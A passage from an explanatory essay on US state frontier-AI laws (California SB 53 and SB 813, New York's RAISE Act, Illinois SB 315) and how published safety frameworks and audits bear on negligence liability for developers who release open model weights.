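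Ng and the members of Congress predicted that developers would respond to SB 1047 by releasing fewer open models. This is plausible, because a company that earns nothing directly from a free release has less revenue to weigh against a small chance of an enormous verdict than a company that charges for every use. A developer can also avoid the question of whether releasing the weights was reasonable by keeping them private.

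Neither Ng nor the SC Media report of the congressional letter offers data for the prediction. SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody could observe how developers responded to it. OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025 and Z.AI published GLM-5.3 in 2026, though both companies could already face negligence claims in the United States. These releases show that ordinary negligence law does not stop all open publication, but not how many other models companies held back or whether the bill would have made a difference.

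Evidence of fewer releases would also be hard to interpret, because companies keep weights private for commercial reasons as well as legal ones. And if a developer withholds a model because it really is too dangerous to publish, the law is working as intended. The loss worth measuring is the number of reasonable releases that developers abandon because they cannot tell whether a jury would approve of them, and nobody appears to have measured it.

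### What state laws since the veto require

Since Newsom's veto, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models. These laws mostly require developers to describe their own precautions, rather than addressing the complaint about vagueness by spelling out what reasonable care requires.

California's SB 53 became law in 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the near-final text, large developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". These are developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The framework explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to release a model. The committee states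 that the bill does not prescribe particular standards, so a company must explain whether and how it manages the risk but can choose its own method.

New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Legislators later amended it to follow California's approach. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended act with laws that generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risks. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the requirements in California, Illinois and New York as nearly identical. The California and Illinois laws contain no ban on unreasonably risky deployment, so New York's was probably removed.

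The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework. In contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

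| Law | Published safety plan | Outside audit | Ban on unreasonably risky release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Required | Not required | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Required | Not required | Probably removed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required from 2028 | Required every year from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 | Not required | Voluntary | No |

The Illinois auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the act, which includes whether the company has followed its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework is good enough, so a company could promise very little, keep its promises and receive a favourable report.

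The penalties are also modest. In Illinois, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a first penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of that revenue. California's maximum is $1 million.

### What the new laws say about copies

SB 53 and SB 315 both define "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. A large developer that publishes weights must therefore issue a transparency report with a summary of its risk assessments, just as it would for a hosted model.

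The two acts have no equivalent of SB 1047's rules on derivatives. But their definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that deploying the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in specified kinds of incident. If a company makes a model available for modification, some foreseeable results of deployment will come from modified copies. The natural reading is that the company's framework should address those results, though the acts let the company decide how.

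Other duties shrink once the weights are public. The frameworks must explain how a company secures its *unreleased* weights against theft and tampering, but this does not apply to weights that anyone can download. Developers must also report serious incidents, in Illinois within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If the original developer learned that a modified copy had helped to kill people, its safest course would be to report it. But the acts do not require it to look for such incidents, and they refer to incidents involving "its" models without specifying whether a stranger's modified copy still counts.

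California's legislators had considered more explicit requirements. The same committee's earlier analysis, *SB 53* (2025), covers the July version of the bill, which would have required a developer to describe how it monitored for incidents, but only "to the extent" that it controlled the model. If releasing a model posed a catastrophic risk, the developer would also have had to publish its reasons for releasing it anyway. The September analysis lists neither requirement. With the published reasons, a later jury would have had a written account of why the developer chose to give up control.

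### A published plan in a negligence case

None of this prevents an injured person from suing for negligence. SB 315 gives individuals no right to sue over violations of the act, but it provides that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. The published framework may matter most as evidence in a negligence case.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to fine-tune a model on biological data and test the result before publishing the weights. The company misses a deadline, skips the test and releases the model. Someone then uses a modified copy to make a toxin. The victims can show the jury that the company thought the test was worth doing and was able to do it. They would still have to prove that the test would have changed the outcome.

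The promise would not automatically set the legal standard. American courts commonly admit a company's internal rules as evidence but don't treat every departure from them as negligent, because doing so would penalize companies for setting themselves high standards. Breaking a safety statute can establish carelessness in some situations, as when a driver breaks a traffic law. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a breach of these acts the same way, particularly if the developer had only failed to publish something.

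A developer that followed its framework could cite it in its defence. It could show that it had chosen its precautions before anyone was hurt, which would help counter hindsight bias, and in Illinois it could also present an auditor's report. But the plaintiff could reply that the plan was inadequate from the start. For example, a framework written for a hosted model might rely on filters and account suspensions, which could not work once the company published the weights.

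Over time, the published frameworks should make industry custom easier to prove, because a jury could compare a dozen of them and see which precautions most companies take. SB 53 and SB 315 both require companies to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which could make the frameworks more alike.

The laws may also encourage companies to promise less. A specific promise exposes a company to a penalty if it breaks the promise, and gives future plaintiffs a document they can use against it. A vague framework reduces both risks. The ban on materially misleading statements gives some protection against empty promises, but it exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances", so even a disclosure law requires someone to decide what was reasonable.

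### From a legal defence to a piece of evidence

California's SB 813 began as a much more direct answer to developers who wanted to know in advance whether they could be held liable. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which records the bill's successive versions, the earliest version on AI would have let private organisations approved by the Attorney General certify models as safe. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything else.

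Legislators weakened this to a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators later dropped the presumption as well.

Even the strong version would have been awkward for open-weight developers. It protected a developer only if the model was certified when the plaintiff was injured, and the certifying organisation could withdraw the certificate. A company that hosted its model could then switch it off, but one that had published the weights would have lost its defence while copies kept running. It was also unclear whether a certificate for the original model would cover an injury caused by a modified one.

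Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a system for approving independent auditors by January 2028, but it doesn't require anyone to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from the development, modification or use of an AI system, an audit that meets a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. SB 1047 used almost the same words about its own factors.

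The wording covers downstream modifiers as well as original developers, so a hospital group that adapts a released model could also offer an audit as evidence. But the audits the act defines examine a company's internal controls for complying with state law. A good result would suggest that the company was well run, but would not show that publishing a particular model was a reasonable risk.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* describes an earlier 2026 version of the act that distinguished minimum legal compliance from an "advanced safety standard". Meeting such a standard would have given a developer stronger evidence of care. The final act leaves the agency to identify standards with the help of working groups. Until it does, developers cannot know how much an audit will help them show reasonable care.

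One Illinois bill would offer much more certainty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could check most of those conditions before release. But the bill would provide this certainty by dropping the reasonable care standard, so a developer who was merely careless would owe the victims nothing. SB 315, the act that Pritzker signed, leaves negligence claims in place.

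### The American Law Institute's project

Judges may eventually get more guidance from the American Law Institute, which began a project in 2024 to draft principles on civil liability for artificial intelligence. Its principles are not binding, but judges and legislators can adopt them, and many American courts already rely on the institute's other work.

The institute's blog, The ALI Adviser, published a summary of Ramakrishnan's article in 2026, but that does not mean the institute shares his defence of negligence.

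A text becomes the institute's official position only after the council and members approve it, which usually takes several years of drafting. In the meantime, developers releasing weights can look to the general Restatements, which judges know well but which were not written with downloadable models in mind.
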